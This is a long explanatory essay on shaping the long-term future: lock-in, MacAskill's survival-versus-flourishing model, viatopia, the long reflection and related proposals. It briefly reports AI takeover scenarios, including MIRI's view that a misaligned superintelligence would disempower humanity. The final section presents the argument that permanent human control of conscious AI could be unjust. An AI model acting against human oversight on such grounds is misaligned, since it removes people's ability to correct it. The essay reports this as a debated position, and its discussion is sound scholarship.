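Assadi and MacAskill both describe a time when people might gain much more control over the direction of history. In *The Choice Transition*, Cotton-Barratt and Douglas (2024) ask when that time would begin. They observe that physics, biological evolution and human culture each gave rise to the next without foresight. People can plan ahead, but so far they do it well only on a small or medium scale, as with a building or a vaccination campaign. Today's world, with its nuclear weapons and climate change, is not what people in the 1870s hoped to leave their descendants.

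The "choice transition" is the process by which deliberate steering becomes the main influence on which new forces emerge. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas expect it if some sufficiently powerful person or group foresees new forces well enough to shape them, cares about the distant future, and can coordinate well enough to act. A well-informed democracy could meet these conditions, as could many groups that disagree but cooperate to avoid outcomes none of them wants. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas judge that the world falls far short of all three.

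AI could help societies coordinate by improving forecasts and by negotiating and monitoring agreements. It could also concentrate power, which would make coordination simpler but leave fewer people with a say. Or it could intensify competition. A company can now succeed while pursuing aims besides profit, partly because its rivals cannot expand at will and their employees have consciences. AI-run rivals might have neither limitation.

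Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think a choice transition is very likely at some point, though they accept that the world might become complicated faster than anyone's foresight improves. They also expect it to be permanent, but this follows partly from their definition, which requires a group to control new forces well enough to keep its position. Whether any group could ever have that much control remains an open question.

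### Why an open future needs some lasting rules

The mechanisms that could preserve a free society could also preserve a tyranny. MacAskill expects a lasting dictatorship to be especially bad, because people who seize power are more likely than average to be cruel, and a dictator never has to face opposing arguments. A bad outcome could also last without a tyrant, since well-meaning parents who designed their children to share their moral views could pass on their mistakes.

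Finnveden and colleagues admit that their definition of lock-in does not separate a rash decision from the settled view of a society that has thought for a long time and remains willing to listen. They suggest that it may be good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. What matters is how much a lasting feature leaves open:

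| Lasting feature | What it fixes | What people can still change |
|---|---|---|
| A ruler's goals, enforced by AI | Almost everything | Only what the ruler allows |
| One moral code, built into every new mind | Moral beliefs | Whatever the code does not cover |
| A ban on weapons that could destroy civilization | One kind of technology | Almost everything else |
| Free elections and debate, protected from takeover | How people make decisions | The decisions themselves |

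Keeping the future open seems to require making some things permanent. If a free society has a constant 0.1% chance each year of falling under a tyranny that nobody can ever remove, it will eventually fall. To stay open for good, it has to keep reducing that risk, so some protection against takeover has to last.

Such protection has its own dangers. Whoever enforces it must be able to detect and stop plots, and could use the same powers to take over. A badly written rule might also block a reform that later generations would have good reason to want. And anyone can claim to be protecting the future from something worse. MacAskill points out that refusing to lock in one's values can look morally reckless both to a liberal who fears fascism and to a fascist who fears liberal democracy.

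Making rules temporary is one way to limit these dangers. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, includes "explicitly temporary commitments" among the ways to keep options open. A society might adopt a rule for 20 years and then decide whether to renew it. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* describes a hopeful counterpart to lock-in escape velocity, in which a short period of reflection makes a longer one possible. People could agree on very little at first and still gain time to work out the rest.

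However, if a rule has an expiry date, a group that has grown powerful by then can let the rule lapse if it is inconvenient. Expiry dates are most useful where people can correct what happens after a rule ends, which may not be possible with claims on space. Nobody can catch up with a probe that has left at close to the speed of light, so an agreement to delay the first claims would fail if it lapsed for even a few days.

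## Weighing survival against the quality of the future

If some outcomes can last for millions of years, people can improve the distant future in two ways. They can make an existential catastrophe less likely, for example by preparing for engineered pandemics. Or they can make the future better if civilization survives, for example by working out how to treat AI systems that may have feelings. People trying to improve the distant future have mostly worked on preventing catastrophe. MacAskill (2025) argues in *Introducing Better Futures* that improving the future if civilization survives deserves about as much priority as preventing catastrophe, because civilization will probably survive this century but is likely to achieve only a small part of what it could.

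### The model and its arithmetic

The argument uses a model from Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with the economist Phil Trammell:

expected value of the future ≈ *S* × *F*.

*S*, for "Surviving", is the probability that no event before 2100 makes a nearly worthless future almost certain. *F*, for "Flourishing", is the average value of the future if civilization survives, as a fraction of the value of a "best feasible future". A best feasible future is better than 99.99% of the futures someone considers possible. Extinction has a value of zero.

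In the model, an AI takeover counts as a failure to survive if the AI then fills space with something worthless. If the AI instead builds a civilization of some value, the takeover counts as survival with a low *F*.

These percentages of value are defined by choices between gambles. A future is worth 10% if a guarantee of it is as good as a 10% chance of a best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. Anyone who prefers a guaranteed good society to that gamble must think the society is worth more than 10%.

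MacAskill's main example has *S* = 0.8 and *F* = 0.1, so the expected value is 0.08. Ending all risk to survival would raise it to 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, a gain of 0.02. Making the surviving future perfect would raise it to 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, a gain of 0.72, or 36 times as much. Raising *F* from 0.1 to 0.125 would do as much good as ending all risk to survival.

For any inputs, the ratio of the two gains is

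*S* / (1 − *S*) × (1 − *F*) / *F*,

which is above 1 whenever *S* is larger than *F*. The last row below describes someone who is pessimistic about survival but fairly hopeful about what would follow it. The other rows use MacAskill and Trammell's inputs.

| *S* | *F* | Gain from ending all risk | Gain from perfecting the surviving future | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 9,801 |
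| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.90 | 361 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.4 |

MacAskill and Trammell settle on a ratio of roughly 100. But the ratio compares the sizes of two problems, and nobody can solve either completely. Suppose $10 million could either remove a hundredth of the risk to survival or close a ten-thousandth of the gap between the expected surviving future and a perfect one. With *S* = 0.8 and *F* = 0.1, spending the money on survival would do nearly three times as much good, even though the gap is 36 times as large a problem.

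### How a good future could lose most of its value

The case for a low *F* begins with the claim that only a narrow range of possible futures would be very good. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) imagine a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happily and do almost anything they like. War is over, nature has recovered, and animals hardly suffer. They argue that even this society could miss most of the value within its reach because of a single mistake, which its inhabitants might never notice.

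Giving digital minds too few or too many rights could be such a mistake. Society might also misunderstand what makes a life go well and fill space with machines that feel constant bliss but have no friends, knowledge or freedom. But if only conscious experience matters, a society of friends and scholars might be wasteful instead.

History gives this some support. Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or cruel punishments. Often even the victims did not see that these practices were wrong.

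Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that value might be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. A society that scores 1 on four factors and 0.1 on a fifth would then have a value of 0.1, although its average score is 0.82. In their toy model, each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future has a value of about 0.031, and a future at the 99.9th percentile has a value of about 0.48. Dividing the first value by the second gives an *F* of about 6.5%.

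This figure depends on the assumptions that the factors multiply and that they are independent:

| How the five factors work | *F* |
|---|---|
| They multiply and are independent | 6.5% |
| They multiply, but all rise and fall together | 17% |
| They are independent, and value is their average | 58% |

*F* also depends on the number of factors, and falls from 26% with two independent factors that multiply to about 2% with ten. Complete independence seems unlikely, because a society that thinks carefully about digital minds will probably think carefully about other moral questions too. So the toy model shows how *F* could be low, but gives little reason to prefer an estimate of 5% over one of 20%.

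### What different moral views imply

Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that the target is narrow on moral views where value has no upper limit and grows in proportion to the resources that people use well. Civilization could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies, so on these views an ideal society that stayed in the Milky Way would achieve about one twenty-billionth of the possible value. A society that reached the other galaxies would still need to find the best uses for their resources, because these are probably far better than ordinary good uses.

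Such views favour a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, over a guaranteed common-sense utopia in our solar system. Many people would take this as a reason to think value does have an upper limit.

A limit on value doesn't always make the target easier to hit. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, humanity's contribution is probably a tiny part of the total. The curve relating resources to value is almost straight over such a small range, so extra resources would keep adding value at nearly the same rate, as if there were no limit.

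The limit might instead apply to the difference that humanity makes. The result then depends on how one combines good and bad. Suppose a common-sense utopia around one star gets halfway to the limit, and an equal amount of bad does as much harm. Now suppose a civilization fills billions of galaxies with good lives, except for one star's worth of misery. If we subtract the misery from the good before applying the limit, this future is almost perfect. If we apply a limit to each separately, the good counts for almost 100% and the misery takes away 50%, so about half the value is lost.

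Only views that subtract the bad from the good first make very good futures easy to reach, and Moorhouse and MacAskill find these views implausible. On such views, if a million galaxies of good exactly cancelled out a million galaxies of bad, adding one common-sense utopia would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one. That is strange, but perhaps no stranger than giving up a guaranteed utopia for a 0.001% chance of something better. Someone who would never take that gamble has a reason to accept a higher *F*.

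People who are unsure which view is right could average them. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, a common-sense utopia is worth almost nothing on a view that sets no limit on value, and 80% on each of two views that set one. With equal weights, the average is about 53%. If every surviving future were this good and *S* were 0.8, the ratio would fall from 36 to about 3.5.

This average assumes that the gap between extinction and a best feasible future is equally important on every view. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that the weight of the unlimited view would then depend on astronomy. Around the 1920s, astronomers learned that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought, which would have cut the view's influence on familiar choices to less than a billionth of what it had been. Moorhouse and MacAskill prefer methods that give the view more weight,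 but concede that such comparisons between views are very difficult.

### Whether later people would find the target

People can hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aircraft are common because engineers design them to fly. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), also by Moorhouse and MacAskill, considers whether later generations would agree on what is best and pursue it.

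People with very different moral views agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom, which are useful for almost any purpose. But once everyone has plenty of them, people will have to choose what to use them for, and they disagree about that. The essay compares moral reflection to walking. People who set out from the same spot will still be close together after ten metres, but after a hundred miles they could be very far apart.

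Past moral progress also gives limited reason for optimism. Groups that suffered discrimination often won their rights by protesting and organising. Farm animals cannot do this, and a company could design digital minds that never complain.

Superintelligent advisers might settle many factual disputes and expose bad reasoning, but people would still have to want their moral advice. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that they would, whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, they may seem so alien that people who learn them don't want to act on them. If there aren't, people who start from different values have little reason to end up with the same ones. Even two people who came to care only about pleasure would have to agree on which experiences are best and what kinds of mind produce them most efficiently.

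This reasoning relies on the earlier claim that only a narrow range of futures is nearly as good as the best. If that range is wide, rough agreement is enough.

Billionaires give away around $50 billion a year, or 6% of the roughly $800 billion that their $16 trillion would earn at a 5% return. This is evidence against the idea that very rich people might also become more generous as they ran out of things to buy for themselves, but it is weak because some billionaires may plan to give later.

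### Bargaining between moral views

People may not need to agree if they can bargain. In *Moral Trade*, Ord describes exchanges that leave both sides thinking that the world is better or that they have met their moral obligations more fully. For example, someone who cares about litter might start recycling if a friend who cares about recycling stops littering.

Compromise over how to use space could bring enormous gains. Suppose 99% of people want a common-sense utopia, and 1% want as many happy beings as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the minority, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argues that rivals for power may each expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for everything. His examples include people whose main aim is to reduce suffering.

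Bargaining works poorly between groups that want every galaxy for different purposes, because whatever one gains the other loses. Bargaining also invites threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture large numbers of them unless an animal lover handed over resources. On views that give suffering great weight, the harm could outweigh much of the good if people carried out even a few such threats.

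Moorhouse and MacAskill's conclusions about whether bargaining would lead to a mostly great future, one at least half as good as the best feasible, depend on the moral view:

| View of value | If people can prevent such threats | If people carry out some threats |
|---|---|---|
| It has a limit, and good offsets bad before the limit applies | Likely | Likely, unless bad things weigh much more than good ones |
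| It has a limit, and good and bad count separately | Likely | Unlikely, and the future may be no better than extinction |
| It has no limit | Unlikely, unless different groups' aims happen to fit together | Unlikely, especially if bad things weigh more |

The table assumes that some people with power hold the right moral view and that nobody closes off the best futures early. A majority could close them off by banning something that only a minority recognises as valuable.

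These arguments changed MacAskill's estimate of *F*. In a 2022 book he put it below 1%. He moved close to 10% after hearing some of the arguments about agreement and bargaining, then settled on 5–10% after studying them further. With *S* at 0.8, the ratio is 396 if *F* is 1%, 76 if it is 5% and 36 if it is 10%. The conclusion that quality is the larger problem holds at all three values, but how much larger depends on judgements that even the conclusion's main defender has revised several-fold.

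### Can anyone raise *F*?

*The Basic Case for Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2026) gives a rough estimate that the quality of the future is perhaps 10 to 100 times as neglected as survival, but that progress on it is 10 to 100 times as hard. MacAskill thinks that if the case for working on quality fails, it will probably be because too little can be done to improve it. He reposted the essay in April 2026, when the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can, spent a week on his essays (Tremlett, 2026, *Better Futures Highlight Week*).

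If the problem is also 100 times as large, these numbers, taken literally, make extra work on quality between 10 and 1,000 times as valuable as extra work on survival. MacAskill concludes only that the two kinds of work are in the same range, so he evidently has limited trust in the multiplication. One reason for caution is that people may neglect quality because progress on it is hard. Most people badly want to survive. By the US government's usual measure, Americans would pay more than $1 trillion to remove a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that killed them all. Few people care what their descendants do with distant galaxies, and some would oppose rights for digital minds because those rights would cost them money.

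Many ways to improve the quality of the future would also need new laws or international agreements, while a single foundation can improve the odds of survival by stockpiling protective equipment. Work on a new field may take years to produce results, and superintelligence may arrive before then.

MacAskill's main reply is that preventing an AI takeover also looked hopeless a decade ago, until researchers founded organisations and found problems to work on. They can likewise start with small versions of later questions, such as which values to give today's AI systems or who may mine asteroids. A reader of Forethought's newsletter doubts the comparison and asks whether that work has made anyone safer. The question is fair, because the growth of AI safety shows that people in a neglected field can learn to use money and talent, but not that their work has reduced the danger.

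On another view, the comparison has little practical use. *jackva's quick takes* says of a Forum debate on the subject that few projects predictably affect only survival or only quality. This seems right for much work on AI, since an AI with good values would help with both. But someone choosing between a career in pandemic prevention and one in space law does have to weigh survival against quality.

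### When survival and quality go together

Multiplying *S* by *F* hides any connection between them. MacAskill and Trammell give an example in which the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If it is well run, *F* is 19% and the risk of catastrophe is 2%. If it is badly run, *F* is 1% and the risk is 38%. On average, *F* is 10% and the risk is 20%, as in the main example.

Suppose somebody prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. Such catastrophes are 19 times as likely in the badly run world, so there is a 95% chance that they saved that world. The future they saved is therefore worth 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9% on average, about a fifth of what they might have assumed. Ending all risk would gain only 0.0038, and the ratio would rise from 36 to about 185.

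A commenter on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, MacAskill's LessWrong announcement of the essays, expects that if people learn to make superhuman AI do what they intend, the future will probably be close to ideal, and that otherwise everyone will die. This link between survival and a good future would favour working on survival. If the chance of survival (*S*) were 0.5 and the value of the future given survival (*F*) were 0.9 of the ideal, for instance, ending all risk to survival would gain nine times as much as perfecting the future.

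The commenter also thought MacAskill's argument required the risk of catastrophe to be below 10%. MacAskill replied that if *F* is 10% or less, the risk only has to be below 90%, though the argument gets much weaker as the risk rises. The commenter largely accepted this but still expected survival and quality to go together.

The two sides disagree about why the world would be in danger. If the cause is general incompetence, it will remain after one disaster is prevented, whereas if the cause is a single technical problem, solving it might fix nearly everything. But another reader pointed out that people would still have to decide whose values the AI should follow, so even a complete technical solution would leave much of *F* undetermined.

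### Futures worse than nothing

MacAskill and Trammell assume that *F* is positive. If it were negative, preventing extinction would make the expected future worse. For example, if a surviving civilization had a 90% chance of a future worth 0.1 and a 10% chance of one worth −1 (as bad as the best feasible future is good), *F* would be 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 1 = −0.01.

Futures with astronomical amounts of suffering (often called "s-risks") therefore affect *F*, not *S*. In the example, halving the chance of the terrible future would raise *F* to 0.045, so preventing suffering could be the most valuable way to improve the quality of the future. One reader on LessWrong thought vast suffering was almost the default outcome, because of digital minds and the spread of wild animals into space.

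MacAskill estimates that, given uncertainty about ethics, suffering should count perhaps four to ten times as much as happiness. He still suspects, though he is far from certain, that making good futures better is usually the higher priority. His reasons are that he expects people to miss chances to do good more often than they create terrible things, and that some s-risk researchers have struggled to find reliable ways to reduce those risks.

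In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, part of the Forum's April week, a participant argued that future people would be so different from us that we should expect their world to be neutral on average. Moorhouse answered that the essays left out negative futures only to keep their argument focused. He also listed ways someone might stay hopeful, such as trusting that later people will discover what is valuable, or caring mainly about their own part of the universe and expecting to secure it through bargaining.

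### Duties to the living and doubts about the target

The model also leaves out everything before 2100, including the deaths of billions of people in an extinction. MacAskill accepts that we have special obligations to people alive now and that these generally favour work on survival; he claims only that long-term consequences matter too. Moorhouse added in the thread that people rarely need a view about the distant future to support Forethought's work, because the same problems could matter enormously within our lifetimes. This argument is convincing for concentrated power, but much less so for the ownership of other galaxies.

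Another participant shared MacAskill's pessimism about *F* but was too unsure to give a number. Moorhouse worried that percentages could mislead people about how good a future would feel. For example, a world without today's pain might be worth 0.001% of the best feasible future, but the people in it would still feel real joy.

A participant, Rafael, asked why anyone should aim at a near-best future if, according to the essays, people will probably miss it. He would rather improve society step by step and settle for a very good state that is easier to reach and keep. Moorhouse agreed that it could be wrong to bet everything on a small chance of a great future, for instance by giving one group total power in the hope that it would choose well. He sees asking whether an action makes great futures more likely as a rule of thumb for finding the action with the best expected result, and he thinks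 even that action might be wrong.

Moorhouse hopes that both approaches will usually recommend the same actions, such as preventing concentrated power. Rafael replied by citing the philosopher Gerald Gaus, who described cases where the nearest improvement would move a society away from the ideal. In those cases people would have to choose between the two, and the case for the nearby improvement gets stronger the more they doubt their picture of the ideal.

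### How projections of AI change the numbers

Faster AI progress could lower *S* by giving safety researchers less time, and *F* by leading people to make lasting decisions before thinking them through. Suppose *S* fell from 0.8 to 0.6 and *F* from 0.1 to 0.05. The risk of catastrophe would double, but eliminating it would still gain 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02, because each surviving future would be worth half as much. Faster progress also limits what anyone can do to raise *F*. MacAskill thinks work on its most neglected parts looks better if AGI is at least three years away. AGI would arrive sooner than that under the AI Futures Project's forecast, but not under most of the LEAP experts' answers.

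Who owns AI mainly affects *F*, by determining who can bargain over the future. Suppose one person in a thousand would come to hold the right moral view. If ten people chosen at random controlled the future, the chance that at least one of them held it would be about 1%. If 5,000 did, the chance would be over 99%, and the few who held that view could bargain with the others for what they valued.

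If the effects of today's choices fade, present work on institutions and values can do little to raise *F* in the long run, while work to prevent extinction would lose less of its value.

Participants in the April thread also disagreed about when a pause in AI development would do most for *F*. One wanted it now, because many chances to improve the future will come early in the transition and then disappear, and feared that AI would get better at technology and persuasion than at philosophy, where nobody can quickly check an answer. Another replied that a pause might be ten times as useful once AI was good enough to help with the problems, and expected philosophy to advance faster than experimental science because it needs only thought. Delaying the pause would do little harm if AI learns to reason well about ethics before people make lasting decisions, but if it first learns only to sound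 convincing, people could make those decisions quickly and on bad advice.

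## What kind of society to aim for

If hardly anyone knows what a near-best future looks like, it is hard to say which society people should work toward. Some writers describe an ideal society. Others propose only the next improvement, a process for deciding later, or a way to share what machine intelligence produces. A few reject the search for a long-run target.

### Finished ideals and small repairs

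Utopians work out what a perfect society would be like and then try to build it. With a definite goal, people can judge which sacrifices are worth making and notice when an easy improvement would lead away from the ideal.

Past visions of a perfect society have a poor record. In the model city of Plato's *Republic*, the rulers censor poetry and secretly rig a lottery that decides who has children with whom. In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill argues that people in every generation have been sure they knew what a perfect society was, and that their descendants found the mistakes obvious. He expects the same of any utopia people design today. AI that faithfully enforced a founder's plan could make its mistakes much harder to correct.

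The philosopher Karl Popper preferred "piecemeal engineering", and the futurist Kevin Kelly later called a similar idea "protopianism". On this view, people should solve the most urgent problems one by one, without a grand vision of where society is going. They can then check whether each change worked and undo it if it did not.

The piecemeal approach works best when problems arrive slowly enough for people to learn from each repair. MacAskill objects that the transition to superintelligence would bring many huge problems at once, and that the approach gives no way to rank them. For example, it doesn't settle whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to make it safer. He compares the approach to climbing by always stepping uphill, which can leave a walker stuck on a low hill because reaching a higher one would mean going down first.

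### Viatopia

MacAskill proposes aiming for a viatopia, an intermediate society that is on track for a near-best future. He compares people today to lost hikers who may not know where they should end up but know they should climb high enough to see around them.

MacAskill also defines a viatopia numerically, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. A society with a 60% chance of such an outcome and a 40% chance of extinction would qualify, but one that was certain to stay pleasant while achieving only 20% of what was possible would not. By his estimates of survival and quality, the present world scores about 4–8%, so a viatopia would need at least six times its expected value.

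It is odd to call a society with a 40% chance of extinction a good place to stop and think. MacAskill has another definition for people who doubt that anyone can measure value on such a scale. Under this definition, a viatopia is a society that is very likely to lead to a near-best outcome and very unlikely to lead to an astronomically bad one. The risky society does not meet this definition, and the definition seems closer to what most people would want.

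To say what a viatopia might contain, MacAskill borrows from the philosopher John Rawls, who used "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. The equivalents for a whole society might include:

- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technology
- the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition
- the ability to gain from trade
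- a very low risk of catastrophe

A viatopia would also need ways to choose its direction. In a list he calls provisional, MacAskill suggests keeping many futures possible, helping people reflect on their values, organising debate so that better arguments win, and making the arrangement hard to overturn.

A reader of *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* asked on the Effective Altruism Forum when its approach would lead to different actions from piecemeal reform, since reformers already want wealth, knowledge and peace. The two approaches differ when a quick gain would rule out later choices. For example, a poor country might sell its future claims to asteroids to pay for hospitals. If every poor country did so, a few buyers could end up owning resources that later generations badly wanted.

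Another reader, David Mathers, asked why we should expect people to be better at describing a viatopia than a utopia. The example of the hikers is a fair answer for goods that help with almost any aim, but a weaker one for the methods of debate, because people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, as Wei Dai pointed out in the same discussion. He thinks solving this may take a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy that is convincing enough for everyone to accept.

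A commenter on Forethought's newsletter objected to the word "we". The commenter wrote that most people are unwilling or unable to discuss where society should go, and that the rest agree on hardly anything, so expecting a consensus is itself utopian. In an interview by Wiblin (2026), *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill draws a comparison with the American Constitutional Convention that partly answers this objection. The delegates disagreed about a great deal but settled on a process that left room for experiment, which shows that people can agree on a procedure without agreeing on a destination. But the people who take part will shape the procedure. The delegates also protected the slave trade for 20 years, and no enslaved person had a vote.

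A viatopia depends heavily on who holds power. Mathers noticed that the essay did not mention concentrated power or wealth. In the interview, MacAskill says he strongly favours spreading power widely, because he thinks any single ruler probably has the wrong moral views. He accepts that it is not "insane" to favour concentrating power, because if many groups could each destroy the world, having fewer of them might be safer.

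If governments do build superintelligence together, his preferred compromise is a coalition of democracies. If each of five countries had an independent 20% chance of becoming authoritarian, the chance of all five doing so would be about 0.03%. The risks would not be independent, since the same technology or crisis could threaten all five, but a coalition still seems safer than one country acting alone.

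### The long reflection

The best-known version of a viatopia is the long reflection, which MacAskill and Ord have both promoted. In Ord's account, humanity entered a dangerous period in 1945 and has about a one-in-six chance of an existential catastrophe this century. If people reduce the danger to almost nothing, they would then work out what is really valuable before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other stars.

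MacAskill once imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years. *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (Hanson, 2021) collects proposals for a long reflection lasting anywhere from centuries to millions of years. If civilization lasts a billion years, 10,000 years is 0.001% of that time. The best argument for waiting is that intelligent people who thought hard about ethics have still made terrible moral mistakes, as Aristotle did in defending slavery.

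The proposal assumes that people have already made machine intelligence safe. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that anyone could do this without first making the choices that the reflection is supposed to examine. Removing the danger of nuclear war, for instance, might take a world government, and whether to have one is the kind of question people should consider during the reflection.

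Stocker also thinks the arrangement would be unstable. A group that broke the pause and settled space first might gain enormously, and anyone who expected this would have a reason to go even earlier. Preventing this could require an authoritarian government. The debate also might not reach an answer. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Stocker argues that some good ways of life exclude each other, so further thought would not combine them.

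Hanson objects that ordinary changes in technology and custom can, within a few decades, become extremely hard to reverse in combination. *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* quotes his conclusion that blocking all such changes for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics would. People might also come to prefer a static world. If ending the long reflection required broad agreement, a small group could prolong it forever.

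Stopping growth might even make people worse at moral reasoning. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that trade, engineering and competition reward people for seeing the world accurately, and that when nobody can get richer except at someone else's expense, people have more reason to use moral language as a weapon. The article argues for continuing reflection alongside growth and space settlement.

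These objections apply mainly to a general freeze. Hanson allows that people might slow change "in a few limited areas for limited times" to think about especially important actions. MacAskill now says that superintelligence could do so much thinking that reflection might not take many years. Together, these suggest a much more modest proposal, such as a ten-year moratorium on claiming other star systems while everything else continues. A moratorium like this would still need enforcement, but against far fewer activities.

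### Many communities and a right to leave

The philosopher Robert Nozick did not think people needed to agree on one ideal society. His *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) describes a "framework" in which many communities pursue different ideals. People can freely join or leave these communities, and nobody may impose an ideal on others. A minimal state protects everyone's rights and does little else.

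Robert Nozick's main argument is that people differ too much for one community to suit them all. Essential Scholars' *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) describes how he makes the point with a long list of people, including the actress Elizabeth Taylor and the philosopher Bertrand Russell. It is hard to imagine one way of life being best for both.

The framework could also produce evidence about which societies work. One Forum reader suggested paying people with almost no preference between two cities to choose where to live by coin toss. Researchers could then compare how the two groups fared, much as in a drug trial.

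In *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, Ramsahoye (2026) argues that something like Nozick's framework has become the closest thing to a consensus among AI researchers and others who write about good futures after AGI. But the framework only works if communities can maintain their way of life and borders stay open, and advanced AI could undermine both. Personalised propaganda might let one culture absorb all the others. Communities that feared this might use AI to screen every message from outside, or even design children who would never want to leave. Ramsahoye expects culture everywhere to stagnate if communities close their borders and then lose their own traditions.

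A right to leave also needs someone to enforce it. Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* discusses the objections of the political theorist Chandran Kukathas, who thinks even a minimal state would protect the framework poorly. Its taxes could ruin communities that produce little surplus. Protecting the right to leave would also draw it into communities' affairs, since it would have to decide, for example, whether a commune owes departing members a share of its property and whether children must learn what life is like elsewhere. Copied minds make enforcement harder still, because a community could hold a million people on a hidden computer.

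### Abundance as a reason to share

Rivals might agree to share if there were enough for everyone. In his 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler asked how people's interests would change if humanity suddenly had a thousand times as many resources. He calls the hoped-for result a Paretotopia (after the economist Vilfredo Pareto), a future in which almost everyone is better off than today and almost nobody is worse off.

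In a later article of the same name, published by AI Prospects, Drexler imagines two rivals dividing resources that have grown by either 50% or a thousandfold. Suppose they start equal, and each values every doubling of its resources equally. Either can accept half of the new total or try to seize 90%, but a failed attempt would leave both where they began. If resources grow by 50%, a rival should try as long as the chance of failure is below about 59%. If they grow a thousandfold, the limit falls to about 8%, because a failed attempt would lose much more.

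The result depends on how much a rival loses by failing. If a rival that fails still gets 10% of the new total, it should accept a risk of failure of up to about 27%, however much resources have grown. Drexler acknowledges that under his simple measure of value, doubling a fortune adds as much as doubling an ordinary income, but he replies that real people would care far more about going from $100,000 a year to $200,000 than from $100 million to $200 million.

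Paretotopia assumes that AI brings vast growth and that people understand this early enough to change their plans. It works less well for things that more production cannot supply, such as high status or power over others. Fear could also cause conflict between rivals even if both were rich. Drexler thinks defences could keep the weaker side safe even when resources are very unequal, but says this needs more research. A very unequal society could also satisfy his definition, since one person can gain a little while another gains a galaxy.

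### Purpose once work is unnecessary

If machines did all the work and everyone had plenty, people would still have to find something to do. Bostrom's 2024 book *Deep Utopia* starts from a "solved world", in which technology and good government have dealt with the practical problems. Clearer Thinking's interview with him, *The path to utopia* (2024), discusses how people might find purpose when AI does all the labour.

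Technology could add to the difficulty of losing paid work by making much of people's spare-time effort unnecessary too. Someone who runs to stay healthy could take a drug with the same benefits. A machine might comfort a baby better than its parent could. The world would also be "plastic", meaning people could reshape almost anything, including their own feelings, so they could even remove their boredom directly.

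People could still choose goals that require their own effort. A golfer wants to get the ball into the hole with a club, even though carrying it there would be easier. Friendship and tradition can also give people reasons to do something themselves. When a daughter sings at her father's funeral, a better singer could not take her place, because it matters that she is the one singing.

This is a good reply to the fear that abundance would make every life pointless, though it may not comfort people who want others to need their work. However, the argument offers no route for a society aiming for a deep utopia. It assumes that people have already made AI safe and shared its benefits, which are the problems most other proposals try to solve.

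### Growth first, or communities first

Some people think the search for a long-run target starts in the wrong place. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three texts that disagree sharply about AI. With only one text per school of thought, the comparison is better evidence about the texts than about everyone who broadly agrees with them.

The investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) calls for faster technological growth on the grounds that "everything good is downstream of growth." Andreessen argues that markets discover what people need better than planners can, and that technology is the only unlimited source of growth. The best argument for this view is that people also die when progress is slow, some of them from diseases that AI might soon have cured.

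The manifesto assumes that more technology can fix whatever problems technology creates, which is reasonable for polluted rivers but not for extinction or a permanent tyranny. It also assumes that markets will meet people's needs generally. They do so today partly because most people can sell their labour, and AI might leave them unable to.

The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) wants technology to serve marginalised communities and wants those communities to help lead the work. It rejects the idea that AI must develop in any particular way. People should be free to refuse a harmful system even when engineers can build it. One advantage of this approach is that people harmed by a technology often notice its faults before its owners do. It also gives people something to do now, whatever they believe about superintelligence.

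A community can refuse a face-recognition system for its own streets more easily than it can refuse the effects of AI that other people build, such as lower wages or a new weapon. Community control would therefore need support from national law, and sometimes from treaties. Without that support, communities that refused AI would still bear its effects while others decided how to use it.

### Human control and AI heirs

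All these targets leave open whether people should stay in charge forever. One reason they should is that they would otherwise hand their future to machines whose values nobody can check. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose text Oldenburg and Papyshev also examine, argues that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would disempower and destroy humanity. People might also be unable to take back control once they had given it up.

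Permanent human control of AI could be a serious injustice if some AI systems are conscious and want things for themselves. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, find it plausible that most minds that ever exist will be digital. If those minds had lives much like ours, a rule that only biological humans may govern would exclude most of the people it affected.

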